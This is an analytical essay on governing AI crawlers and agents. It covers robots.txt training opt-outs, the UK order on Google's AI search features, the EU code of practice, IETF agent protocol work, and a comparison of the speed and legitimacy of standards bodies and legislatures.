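The newspaper's two lines refusing training will not have the same effect everywhere. Google already has its own token, Google-Extended, which controls both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in a Google service for developers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's plan to treat the shared token as a block on Google-Extended unless the site mentions Google-Extended. A newspaper that refuses training will therefore also disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini app. It can return by allowing Google-Extended, but that also allows training.

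Microsoft offers publishers one setting for AI training, one for grounding, and a third that permits grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the services it sells to other companies (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). A publisher could keep its articles out of training and still have Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite them.

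However, Microsoft's change could surprise some sites that use the NoArchive and NoCache tags to limit what Microsoft's AI does with their pages. These tags will stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027, and a page without a new setting will then allow grounding by default until Microsoft crawls it again. Sasson adds that once Microsoft finds a new setting anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. A publisher who converts a few pages as a test could therefore remove the limits on all the others.

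OpenAI's existing crawler rules stay in force alongside the token. Sasson found no statement from the company about which takes precedence if they conflict.

These differences follow from how the token came about. Kelley took the definition of training from the group's vocabulary, so the four companies start from the same meaning. Grounding had no agreed definition, and Google bundled it with training while Microsoft made it a separate choice that defaults to yes.

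### No IETF status, and no search preference

The token is not an IETF standard. The IETF's page for Kelley's draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, carries the usual notice that it has "no formal standing". Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 individual drafts a year. The group had not considered Kelley's draft when Cooper wrote, ten days before the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco opened. The group could adopt the draft, merge parts of it into its own attachment document, or do neither.

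Cooper thinks this may not matter much. If the largest companies read the token and site owners add it to their files, it could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. That seems right, particularly because if the group later agreed on a different format, it would have to ask millions of site owners to edit a file that already worked.

Still, the companies did not bypass the group completely. They used its definition, and Google said it would keep working there on the token and the rest of the vocabulary. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all been active in the group. Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions as minimal, although OpenAI mentioned "continued participation" in its announcement. A generous reading is that the companies released the one piece on which the group had nearly agreed so that publishers could use it sooner. A less generous one is that they picked the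 piece that burdens them least, and that the pressure to agree on the others will now fall.

Cooper's second criticism supports the less generous reading. The token has no counterpart for search, although two of the companies behind it together hold almost the entire web search market. Kelley could have taken the search definition from the same vocabulary draft, and a site could then have easily declared that it wanted search but not training.

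Her point needs some qualification. Refusing training through the token will not affect a site's ranking in Google or Bing, so a site can already have search without training at these companies. But it cannot use the token to limit a company to search alone. Many publishers want that limit, which would also rule out AI summaries.

### The UK order on Google search

By then the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had taken up AI summaries directly. A 2024 act allows it to set binding rules for a company with "strategic market status" in a digital market, and to fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025.

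On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that publishers will also be able to opt out of AI model training, and that Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to make the changes. According to Digiday, no major regulator had previously made Google offer publishers this kind of control over AI search features. The order covers UK sites. Google announced the same day that it would offer the control worldwide, but it could withdraw that promise outside the UK.

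The order filled a gap. According to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*, until 2026 a publisher could not keep a page out of Google's AI features without also removing it from search or damaging how it appeared there. The nosnippet tag kept a page out of AI Overviews but also removed the excerpt under the page's link, which helps persuade people to click. Google-Extended did not help, because it governs Gemini, not AI Overviews.

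The CMA could deal with AI answers more easily than the IETF group because it did not need Google to agree and its rules were much easier to draft. It was regulating one company, whose AI features already existed and had names. The IETF group needed a definition that would work for every company and for products not yet built, without accidentally banning translation tools.

This approach produces a narrow rule. The order does not cover an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic that summarises a British newspaper for its user. The CMA even left out Google's own Gemini assistant when it gave Google its special status. If assistants take over much of the work of search, the CMA will have to extend its rules, and each extension will need its own investigation and consultation.

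Publishers also doubt that they can afford to opt out. Google has begun telling them how their pages appear in its AI features, but its reports do not include clicks, according to Search Engine Journal. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has argued that AI Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits by people who leave almost at once. Without click figures, publishers cannot test this claim or work out what they would lose or gain by opting out.

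Better data would not remove a further difficulty. A newspaper that opts out alone will probably not make the AI summary disappear, because Google can write it from a rival's report of the same event and link to the rival. The newspaper would be better off only if most of its competitors also opted out, and the order lets each of them decide separately.

### The EU code and robots.txt

The European Union approached the question through copyright. Under the 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, but the directive does not specify a format. The AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

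The copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it. Signatories must also identify and comply with other machine-readable signals if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically up to date, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed through an inclusive process in the EU.

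The IETF group's charter excluded enforcement, but the Code provides some. Ignoring robots.txt used to break only a convention. A crawler operator that has signed the Code's copyright chapter now also breaks a commitment it uses to show regulators that it obeys the law. Meta and xAI did not sign that chapter and have made no such commitment.

Open Future writes that stakeholders widely expected the Code to incorporate or refer to the signals the IETF group was developing. Instead, the two processes diverged over scope, legal basis and the purpose of a signal. The Code also came out in July 2025, before the group had a finished standard for the Code to cite. RFC 9309 was available, but it controls which crawlers may fetch a page and does not address training. A European publisher who relies on it has to name every training crawler, a task the workshop had complained about in 2024.

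It is unclear whether the October token counts under the Code. Google describes it as "consistent with" the Code because the Code recognises robots.txt as a main way to express preferences. But a crawler that follows RFC 9309 exactly skips any group that does not name it, so a signatory could probably ignore the token and still keep the first promise. The second promise would cover the token if the IETF adopted it as a standard, or perhaps if enough rights holders used it. The European Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which signals signatories should recognise, about ten months before Kelley published his draft.

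The AI Preferences group's decision on the draft could therefore matter in law as well as in engineering. If the draft becomes an RFC, any company that has signed the copyright chapter will find it much harder to explain why it does not honour the token, even if it had no part in the October announcements.

Under the Code, signatories that run search engines are only "encouraged" to make sure that a site's refusal of training does not directly harm its place in their index. Participants in the IETF group raised the danger of such harm in March 2026, but neither the group nor the Code has a binding rule against it.

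By December 2026, a website had several partial ways to opt out of AI training, depending on where it was located and which company was crawling its pages.

| Date | Venue | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice | Signatories to the copyright chapter follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable signals | Which newer signals count; protection for a site's place in search is only encouraged |
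| 3 June 2026 | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Google must let publishers refuse AI search features and model training, within nine months | Other companies' assistants and agents; sites outside the UK, which rely on Google's promise; what opting out costs a publisher |
| 19 August 2026 | IETF AI Preferences group | Draft definitions of training and search, which the group has since revised | Formal consensus on the text; any category for AI answers |
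| 30 October 2026 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | One robots.txt token for refusing AI training, which Microsoft will honour from 1 February 2027 | Whether the IETF adopts it; a way to permit search and nothing else; whether refusing training also removes a site from AI answers |

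## Which venue is faster

The dispute over AI training gives some reason to doubt that engineers make rules faster than legislatures, despite the common complaint that legislation takes too long. The IETF's AI Preferences group missed two deadlines without finishing its vocabulary, whereas the UK regulator ordered Google to offer an opt-out less than eight months after giving the company special status.

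"Faster" can refer to the time a body takes to agree on a first text, the time until most of the people concerned use it, or the time it takes to correct a mistake. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on the others. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, and crawler operators soon adopted it. The IETF took it up only in 2019, when it had already worked for 25 years, and published RFC 9309 in 2022. By contrast, the IETF published a first specification of IPv6, the successor to the internet's core protocol, in 1995, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users were connecting over it, because a network gains little by switching before the others do.

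### Why IETF standards take years

Stephen McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median RFC in 2001 came out about fifteen months after its first draft. By 2020 the median was more than three years. These figures cover only drafts that became RFCs and leave out the time spent getting a group chartered.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe looked for the cause of an earlier slowdown. He studied drafts that IETF working groups produced between 1993 and 2003, when companies were joining the IETF in large numbers. He estimated how commercial each group was from the ratio of company email addresses to university and non-profit addresses on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

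Standards might have slowed for other reasons, such as harder technology or overworked reviewers. Simcoe therefore compared them with the informational and experimental RFCs that the IETF also publishes. These go through much the same process, but products don't have to follow them to work together, so companies have less reason to fight over them. If reviewers were just overworked, both kinds of document should have slowed equally. Simcoe found that standards took longer, and that the gap was wider where the commercial share was higher.

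Simcoe's explanation is that committee members can accept a proposal or hold out for another. Engineers who only want a good standard will settle fairly early. A company that has already built a product around one proposal has more to lose, so it holds out longer, and a committee that needs broad agreement can't simply outvote it. The delay has some benefit, since in Simcoe's model a proposal has to be better to win over members with more at stake. His data are old, and companies may have been more active on the hardest standards, which would produce some of the same pattern. But the explanation fits the AI Preferences group well, because its members agreed fairly easily on what training means and got stuck on AI answers, where publishers and search companies had the most money at stake.

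The OAuth working group had a similar dispute. It published its first draft of OAuth 2.0 in April 2010 and the RFC in October 2012. A few months before the RFC came out, the lead editor, Eran Hammer, resigned and took his name off the document, complaining that the group had not reconciled the needs of large enterprises with those of ordinary websites.

### The agent protocol proposal

The IETF's attempt to standardise communication between agents is at a much earlier stage. In July 2025 an IETF session that sorts new proposals considered a scheme for "agent://" addresses and recommended an exploratory "birds of a feather" (BoF) meeting. In October Jonathan Rosenberg posted a draft framework for agent protocols. By mid-January 2026 Dave Raggett of the W3C was describing plans for an IETF group that would produce a framework, a protocol for sessions between agents, and a protocol for agents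 to collaborate on tasks.

The IETF held a coordination session in Shenzhen on 18 March. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session's purpose as surveying current work at the IETF, the W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP (the mobile network standards body), and identifying what the IETF could take on. The organisers did not intend the session to form a group.

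Two months later, on 17 May, Suresh Krishnan (2026) submitted *Agent Communication Protocols*, a request for a session that could form a working group. The IETF's leadership approved it on 11 June. Krishnan expected 200 people, but the IETF's attendance list for the agentproto BoF in Vienna on 23 July has 368 names. At the end, the chairs asked for shows of hands through the meeting software. The results are in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, the chat and the slides.

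| Question to the room | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
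| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People voted three to one to form a group with this charter, but also three to one against the charter's scope. They most likely wanted a group and expected to rewrite its charter. They disagreed about what to change. Stephen Farrell would have dropped the framework and waited for someone else to show that agents can pass authorisation information around safely. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of new features that would work. Altanai Bisht wanted to add signals that would help applications detect fake calls and other misuse. A chair therefore can't tell from the count of 124 objections whether to narrow or widen the scope.

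The last question, about building the software, matters most for how soon anyone would use the protocol. Of the 110 people who answered it, 42 offered to build the software, while more than three times as many people offered to write or review the documents. The number of willing implementers may be higher, since few people answered and engineers cannot always commit their employers. Even so, 42 is a small number for a protocol that would have to compete with others already in wide use.

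According to the minutes, all eight results were non-binding, with consensus to be confirmed on the mailing list. Blair Hayes (2026) wrongly reported in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". In Vienna, the area director, Charles Eckel, promised only a new mailing list and encouraged people to keep working on the charter.

The status of agentproto after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco is unclear. The charter of a separate group on agent discovery, approved in October, names agentproto as an example of the working groups it will coordinate with, and the agenda for the meeting's AUDIT session lists agentproto as related work. Neither document gives a date on which the steering group approved a charter for agentproto.

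### The discovery group and its narrower scope

The proposal on agent discovery has moved faster. It covers how a program learns that an agent exists, how to reach it and what it offers. Participants at a BoF in Vienna on 21 July disagreed about how far discovery should reach. Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted to leave it out. Jari Arkko suggested limiting the work to finding things through a party the client already knows and trusts. Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group was going to solve an easy problem resembling DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and had no plan for the difficult ones. The IETF (2026) minutes also record a forecast by the area director, Éric Vyncke, that if the discussion was ready by September, the leadership could consider a charter in October and the group could start work in November.

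Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, was too pessimistic in presenting the lack of an approved charter in Vienna as a deferral. A birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session only advises the steering group, which would not normally approve a charter on the spot.

In late August, the steering group held a ballot on whether the charter was ready for outside review. Mohamed Boucadair had blocked it but withdrew his block, and Roman Danyliw blocked it on 31 August. The IETF's ballot record shows that Danyliw could not see what the scope excluded, because it covered discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between organisations, which might add up to the whole internet. Danyliw also asked whether the charter would let the group ignore security, since it only required the group to "consider" protecting the information that agents exchange.

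The steering group approved a revised charter on 22 October, three months after the BoF. According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter now limits discovery between organisations to cooperating parties with an existing trust relationship, and it requires the working group to protect the integrity of the information. It excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents and judging whether an agent is trustworthy. A user's agent could therefore find all the agents that a particular hotel chain offers its customers, but not the best hotel agent in Lisbon.

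The group started quickly partly because it left out the most disputed questions. But the August version of its charter, also on the IETF's site, gave December 2027 as the date for sending the protocol to the steering group. Hayes noted that the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, already had its own discovery standard, DNS-AID, dating from May 2026.

### Protocols that companies wrote first

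Companies released their own agent protocols without waiting for the IETF. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI, its main rival, announced support in March 2025, and in December Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents built by different companies give one another tasks, in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each protocol had an agreed text when it was released because a single company had written it and didn't need anyone else's consent.

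Protocols such as MCP could be written quickly partly because they relied on standards that took longer to develop. MCP sends its messages over HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, and uses OAuth for permissions. Its first version had no standard way for a remote service to check whose authority an application had. Anthropic added one based on OAuth in March 2025 and substantially revised it in June. An IETF group would probably have raised the gap before publication, but might still have been discussing it a year later.

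MCP also changes quickly. The version dated 28 July 2026, eight months after the one before it, removed sessions from the protocol. Previously, a service could give an application a session number to include in every later request. If the service ran on many machines, a request would fail if it reached one that did not recognise the number. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that each request now carries everything the service needs to handle it. The new version also formalised a way to add optional features separately, so developers who don't need them can ignore them.

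Five days earlier in Vienna, the agentproto proponents had asked the IETF to work on a session protocol for agents. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat that MCP was about to drop its sessions and asked how the two would fit together. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on an IETF one when they already handled sessions and context at scale. Rosenberg took MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed, one that could keep a session going and still spread the load over many machines. That is a reasonable answer, but if a standards group takes two or three years to finish, its intended users could easily have solved the problem another way by then.

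Ted Hardie suggested that the group could reduce this risk by concentrating on passing context, such as what the user asked for, between companies. MCP and A2A developers might see that as an addition to their protocols instead of a replacement. Somebody from the MCP project has already proposed a change to the charter, and Dapeng Liu, one of the proponents, took this as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

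### From the AI Act's proposal to its application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The process took about three years and three months, close to the median time for an RFC in 2020. European legislators were not slow by the IETF's standards, given that the Act has 113 articles and affects most of the economy, while a typical RFC covers one narrow technical subject.

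The Act's duties took longer to take effect. Its bans, for instance on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the disclosure duty in Article 50 since August 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were also due in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

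Much of that delay came from engineers. The Commission's 2023 request asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, and they adopted the first one more than fourteen months late. They have a fair excuse, since the Act was still changing when they began. They also needed agreement among national bodies on subjects such as fundamental rights, which companies and consumer groups see differently. Simcoe's study suggests that such work would be slow. The legislators had assumed that technical experts could fill in the details in time, and they postponed the law partly because the experts could not.

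A legislature can also move much faster than the EU did. Utah's legislature took up a bill on AI disclosure in January 2024, the governor signed it on 13 March, and it took effect on 1 May. The law required businesses using generative AI to deal with consumers to disclose it when asked, and people in licensed occupations to disclose it without being asked. Few IETF groups have gone from a first draft to an RFC in under four months. But Utah is a small state where one party dominates the legislature, and requiring businesses to answer a customer's question truthfully is not very controversial.

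California took longer to legislate on a more contested subject, the safety of large AI models. Its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from much of the industry. He signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

### How long a correction takes

Legislatures have a mixed record of correcting mistakes, though they are often thought to be the worst at it. Utah narrowed its disclosure law in 2025, about a year after it took effect, so that licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in higher-risk situations. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, and the change became law before the August 2026 deadline. But both corrections eased the burden on companies, many of which had asked for the postponement. A correction that imposed new costs would probably meet more resistance.

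The IETF never edits a published RFC. It lists errors separately and makes substantial changes by publishing a new RFC that updates or replaces the old one. OAuth 2.0 included, as a transitional measure, a method in which users typed their passwords directly into the application, the practice OAuth exists to avoid. In January 2025, more than twelve years after the original standard, the IETF published a Best Current Practice forbidding this method. Developers had known for years that they should avoid it, and many had stopped using it long before the IETF forbade it.

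MCP's maintainers can correct mistakes within months, but developers then have to update their services. Anyone who built a service that relied on protocol sessions has to rewrite part of it or keep supporting the old version. Developers can accept the extra work while the protocol is young, and large companies can afford it more easily than a small hotel that paid someone once to connect its booking system.

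### Low-stakes formats and contested questions

When hardly anyone loses from the choice of rule, the quickest route is for a company or a few engineers to publish something that works and let others copy it. It matters little to a hotel where on the operator's website an agent's public key sits, as long as every operator uses the same place. A standards body can then tidy up the text, fix security problems and make sure no single company controls it. This may take three years, but people can use the drafts in the meantime, so the delay does less harm than one would expect from the median figures. A statute would do little to speed this up, and a format written into law would be harder to replace than MCP's sessions were.

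When one side must lose, standards bodies are not clearly faster than legislatures. A group that works by rough consensus has to answer each serious objection, and a company with a lot of money at stake can keep raising them. Legislators can end the argument with a vote, and a regulator with the necessary powers can end it with an order, as the UK regulator did with Google. They can also set a date from which the rule applies to everyone, whereas a finished standard still has to be adopted.

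This advantage depends on a majority being willing to decide. Congress has had proposals on advanced AI before it for much of 2026 and has passed none. The advantage also disappears if legislators hand the contested question back to a standards body, as the EU did with the accuracy of high-risk systems.

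## Whose consent each venue can claim

Legislators can settle a dispute by voting because an electorate gave them that power. Engineers who write protocols are not elected, yet one protocol may shape what agents do in every country at once. Political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean whatever gives people good reason to accept a rule they did not choose, and they usually trace it to three sources.

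*Governing in Europe* (1999), by the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, distinguishes two reasons people may accept a rule. They may have had a say in it, for instance by electing the people who made it, or the rule may solve a problem they share. Scharpf called these input and output legitimacy. In a 2013 article Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added "throughput", the quality of the procedure in between. It depends on whether outsiders can follow what is happening, whether the rule-makers listen to them, and whether anyone can hold the rule-makers to account. Schmidt argued that good results can make up for a limited say, and a greater say for poor results. In her view, a fair procedure cannot make up for the lack of either, but a secretive or corrupt one can undermine both.

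### Who takes part in the IETF

The IETF offers more people a say than any other venue, and its mailing lists are free to join. In 2025, 8,590 people posted to a list, registered for a meeting or submitted a draft, according to the IETF's snapshot of that year.

Attending a meeting costs more. The fees that Daley, the IETF's executive director, proposed for 2026 run from $950 to $1,300 for a week on site, before travel and a hotel, and from $270 to $390 for a week online. But anyone who cannot afford the online fee can have it waived without giving a reason. At the July 2026 meeting in Vienna, 397 of the 672 people who had registered to attend online used a waiver, according to the IETF's provisional figures. Participants in the meeting came from 77 countries.

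Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In the IETF's latest community survey (IETF, 2026), regular participants reported spending a median of six hours a week on its work, and every type of participant complained most about the time it takes to read the emails and documents. An engineer whose employer pays for those hours can find the time much more easily than someone who runs a small website.

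The IETF also works in English. APNIC's *The results of the first IETF Community Survey* (2021) describes respondents' English as excellent and their support for English and email as very strong. This is to be expected, because the survey covered people who had already joined English-language mailing lists, and anyone whose English was too weak to follow the lists was unlikely to be among them.

The 2025 survey is the best evidence of where participants come from, though it is rough. The IETF sent it to about 50,000 addresses and received between 1,480 and 1,700 replies.

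| Region | Share of respondents | Sector | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 40.6% | Business | 53.3% |
| North America | 35.9% | Academia | 22.2% |
| Asia | 11.2% | Civil society | 9.2% |
| Africa | 3.2% | Government | 8.3% |
| Latin America | 3.1% | None of these | 4.2% |
| Oceania | 2.7% | No answer | 2.8% |
| Middle East | 1.3% | | |
| No answer | 2.0% | | |

Asia has well over half of the world's people but about a ninth of the respondents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI standards work generally, where small firms, Indigenous communities and poorer countries are poorly represented, and recommends paying for more of them to attend. The IETF's fee waivers don't help people find the six hours a week.

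The IETF does better on procedure, with public mailing lists and an appeals process that people use. Between the March and July meetings of 2026, the steering group received six appeals and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) received three. One came from the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who disputed a finding of consensus. The board responded about two months later.

Participants also have some control over who leads them. A committee of ten people, drawn at random from volunteers with a record of taking part, appoints the members of the steering group and the IAB (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). Twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader, and removal needs a three-quarters majority of a second randomly drawn committee.

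MCP, which many agents already use, has nothing like this. Its two lead maintainers hold lifetime appointments and have the final word, and the wider community cannot remove them. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. They note that PyTorch, another open-source project, gives its lead maintainer similar authority but lets a large majority of core maintainers dismiss that person. MCP's claim to legitimacy therefore depends almost entirely on its results. Developers adopted it freely because it was useful. That is a fair argument for developers, but a weaker one for a hotel guest whose agent uses MCP to make a booking and who has probably never heard of it.

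The IETF's history gives some support to judging a standard by its results. In the 1980s its protocols competed with a design negotiated by national delegations at ISO. The European Community, national telephone authorities and large computer makers all endorsed the ISO design. It had a much stronger formal mandate, but the delegations had to reconcile so many interests that the design was very hard to build. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over the protocols they meant to replace.

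### Deciding for people who are not there

Most people affected by a protocol will never join a mailing list, so the IAB has tried to say whose interests participants should serve. *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, RFC 8890, 2020) sets out the board's view that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. The term covers the people whose activities a standard supports, including people who use nothing themselves, such as someone in a photograph that a system processes.

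Nottingham admits that the IETF has no special insight into what is good for users. He therefore argues that working groups should seek out the communities they might affect and meet them in their own venues, instead of expecting them to subscribe to a mailing list. He writes that civil society organisations are often the best-informed advocates for users but do not necessarily represent them.

One weakness of the document is that it records the consensus of the IAB's thirteen members, not the IETF's, so a working group can disregard it. Another is that it leaves each group to decide what counts as harm to users, and end users often disagree with one another. A person who asks an agent to summarise a local newspaper is an end user, and so are the newspaper's other readers, who may lose it if nobody visits its site. Nottingham lists publishing among the roles an end user can have, so even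 the newspaper's owner may qualify. For conflicts like this, he sensibly advises the IETF to minimise harm and document any trade-off it cannot avoid, but this leaves open whose interests should come first.

Twenty years earlier the IETF had faced a conflict between users and governments. Many countries required telephone companies to provide wiretapping features, and a working group on internet telephony asked whether its protocol should include them. IAB and IESG's *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000), or RFC 2804, reports that nearly 500 people subscribed to a special mailing list and 29 spoke at a plenary meeting in Washington. In a show of hands at the end, very few supported adding the features and many opposed them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

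The IETF's leaders declined to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards. They took no moral position, because participants had not agreed on one. They argued that building in police access makes a system more complex and therefore easier for criminals to break into. They also argued that, because interception laws vary from country to country, a body whose authority covers a single jurisdiction is better placed to design for them.

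The refusal did not stop anyone from building wiretaps. Cisco later published its own design for lawful interception, and the steering group attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804. This seems a reasonable way to handle a question on which the IETF had no mandate. Governments could still pass the laws they wanted, and people in countries without such laws did not get the features by default. The same reasoning would apply if one country asked for agents' signatures to reveal their users' names to its police. A show of hands in a Washington hotel is still weak authority for a decision that affected hundreds of millions of internet users, though a decision to include the features would have been harder to defend on that basis.

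### The W3C and copy protection

At the W3C, organisations must pay for membership to have a formal say. In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted the people whom members had placed in W3C groups in July 2024. American organisations supplied 66 per cent of them, followed by Chinese organisations with 8 per cent. Large companies from all countries supplied 69 per cent. Participation is much less concentrated in the groups that anyone can join, and Xavier and colleagues think the membership fee may explain the difference.

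In 2017 these members had to settle a dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets a web page play copy-protected video. The page passes the video to a separate program in the browser, whose code is usually secret, and that program unlocks it. Google, Microsoft and Netflix had proposed the standard in 2012, when viewers still needed extra software, such as Microsoft's Silverlight, to watch films in a browser.

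The main objection was that under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, someone who breaks a digital lock may be liable even if they have a lawful reason, such as looking for security flaws or making a film accessible to blind people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had joined the W3C in 2013 to oppose the work. It later offered a compromise in which the W3C could go ahead if its members promised not to use such laws against people who broke the lock for lawful purposes.

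Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and the W3C's Director at the time, overruled the objections in July 2017 without requiring the promise. He argued that film companies would use copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that a standard inside the browser would expose viewers to less tracking and fewer security problems than the alternatives. EFF and others then forced the first appeal vote in the W3C's history. Members backed the standard 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions. The W3C published it on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

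The W3C followed its rules, and the losing side could appeal. But nearly a third of the voters were opposed, so the result would have failed ISO's test of consensus. The security researchers who faced the legal risk had no vote unless they worked for a member.

Berners-Lee had a strong practical argument, since the main browsers had already built EME and a refusal by the W3C would not have removed it. EFF's best reply was that the companies wanted the W3C's approval, so the W3C could have asked for something in return. But elected members of Congress had passed the copyright law, and EFF was asking a private consortium to soften its effects. Softening them would have helped the researchers, but it is hard to call that more democratic.

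### EFF's objection to the crawler standards

EFF had warmly welcomed RFC 8890, which it called ["just terrific"](EFF).

By 2026 EFF was at odds with an IETF group that Nottingham co-chairs. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, an EFF post that Techdirt republished that June, Noble (2026) objects to the work of both the AI Preferences and Web Bot Auth groups.

Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and even take them offline, and approves of Web Bot Auth's aim of protecting sites from them. But Noble objects to cryptographic identification because it would let sites block whomever they liked, including competitors, dissidents and people who had not paid. If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could charge for a place on it. Noble expects researchers, archivists and start-ups to lose most, because they could not pay. Journalists, comparison-shopping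 services and makers of tools for disabled people also depend on automated access. Noble also warns that the AI Preferences signals could become legally binding in some jurisdictions.

This resembles the EME dispute, because the format itself obliges nobody to do anything and gets its force from a law or business practice elsewhere. Web Bot Auth has no single gatekeeper, since any operator with a website can publish a key, but the newspapers can still all refuse an archive that signs its requests correctly. Sites can already refuse bots they recognise, but signatures would make this easier and more accurate.

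The AI Preferences group has since moved some way towards EFF's position. Noble was writing about proposals that also covered AI-generated output, which the August 2026 draft left out. Noble says EFF and its allies have successfully resisted some of the worst proposals, so they evidently had a say. They mainly complain about whom the results would serve. The IETF's preference for end users doesn't clearly settle that question, because the archive's readers and the newspaper's readers are both end users.

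### Elections and borders

An elected legislature has the simplest claim to consent. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and voters could remove its members three months later. The public cannot vote out IETF leaders. Still, only about half of eligible voters took part in the 2019 election that chose this Parliament, and hardly any of them were probably thinking about AI agents.

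Legislatures have less of a procedural advantage over standards bodies than one might expect. The European Parliament debates and votes in public, and courts can review what it passes. But negotiators for the Parliament and the Council of national ministers settled the most disputed parts of the AI Act in December 2023, in more than thirty hours of closed talks. When the IETF works out a comparable compromise, anyone can read the arguments in its mailing-list archive.

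The greatest difficulty with a legislature's claim to consent is that its rules often bind people outside its borders, who cannot vote for it. The AI Act binds a company in Nairobi that sells a booking agent in the EU, although Kenyans do not elect the EU's legislators. California's SB 53 binds developers whose models people use all over the world, although only Californians elect the legislature that passed it.

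One answer is that the Nairobi company chose to sell in Europe, as a toymaker might, and can leave. That answer is weaker for agents than for toys, because an agent may visit a European website for a Kenyan user without anyone having decided to enter a European market. Another answer is that World Trade Organization rules require governments to give notice of many draft product rules and to consider other governments' comments, though a right to comment gives a government less influence than a vote would.

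### Standards as part of the law

Harmonised standards have a more complicated claim to consent, because elected legislators delegate the details to unelected bodies. Until recently, the public often had to pay to read these standards. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards organisations' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

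The EU's highest court overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024 (CJEU, 2024). It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, such as the presumption of conformity. One of the four standards had a further legal effect, because EU chemicals law required manufacturers to use its test for nickel.

The court reasoned that people must be able to read a standard that is part of the law, both to know their obligations and to check whether others are meeting theirs. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether the standards organisations could hold copyright in such texts.

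Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark. Standards organisations earn money by selling their documents, and if that income fell they might try to recover it from participants. SBS (2024), which represents small firms in European standardisation, responded the day after the decision that free access must not reduce small firms' participation. Making standards free for everyone to read could narrow the range of people who write them.

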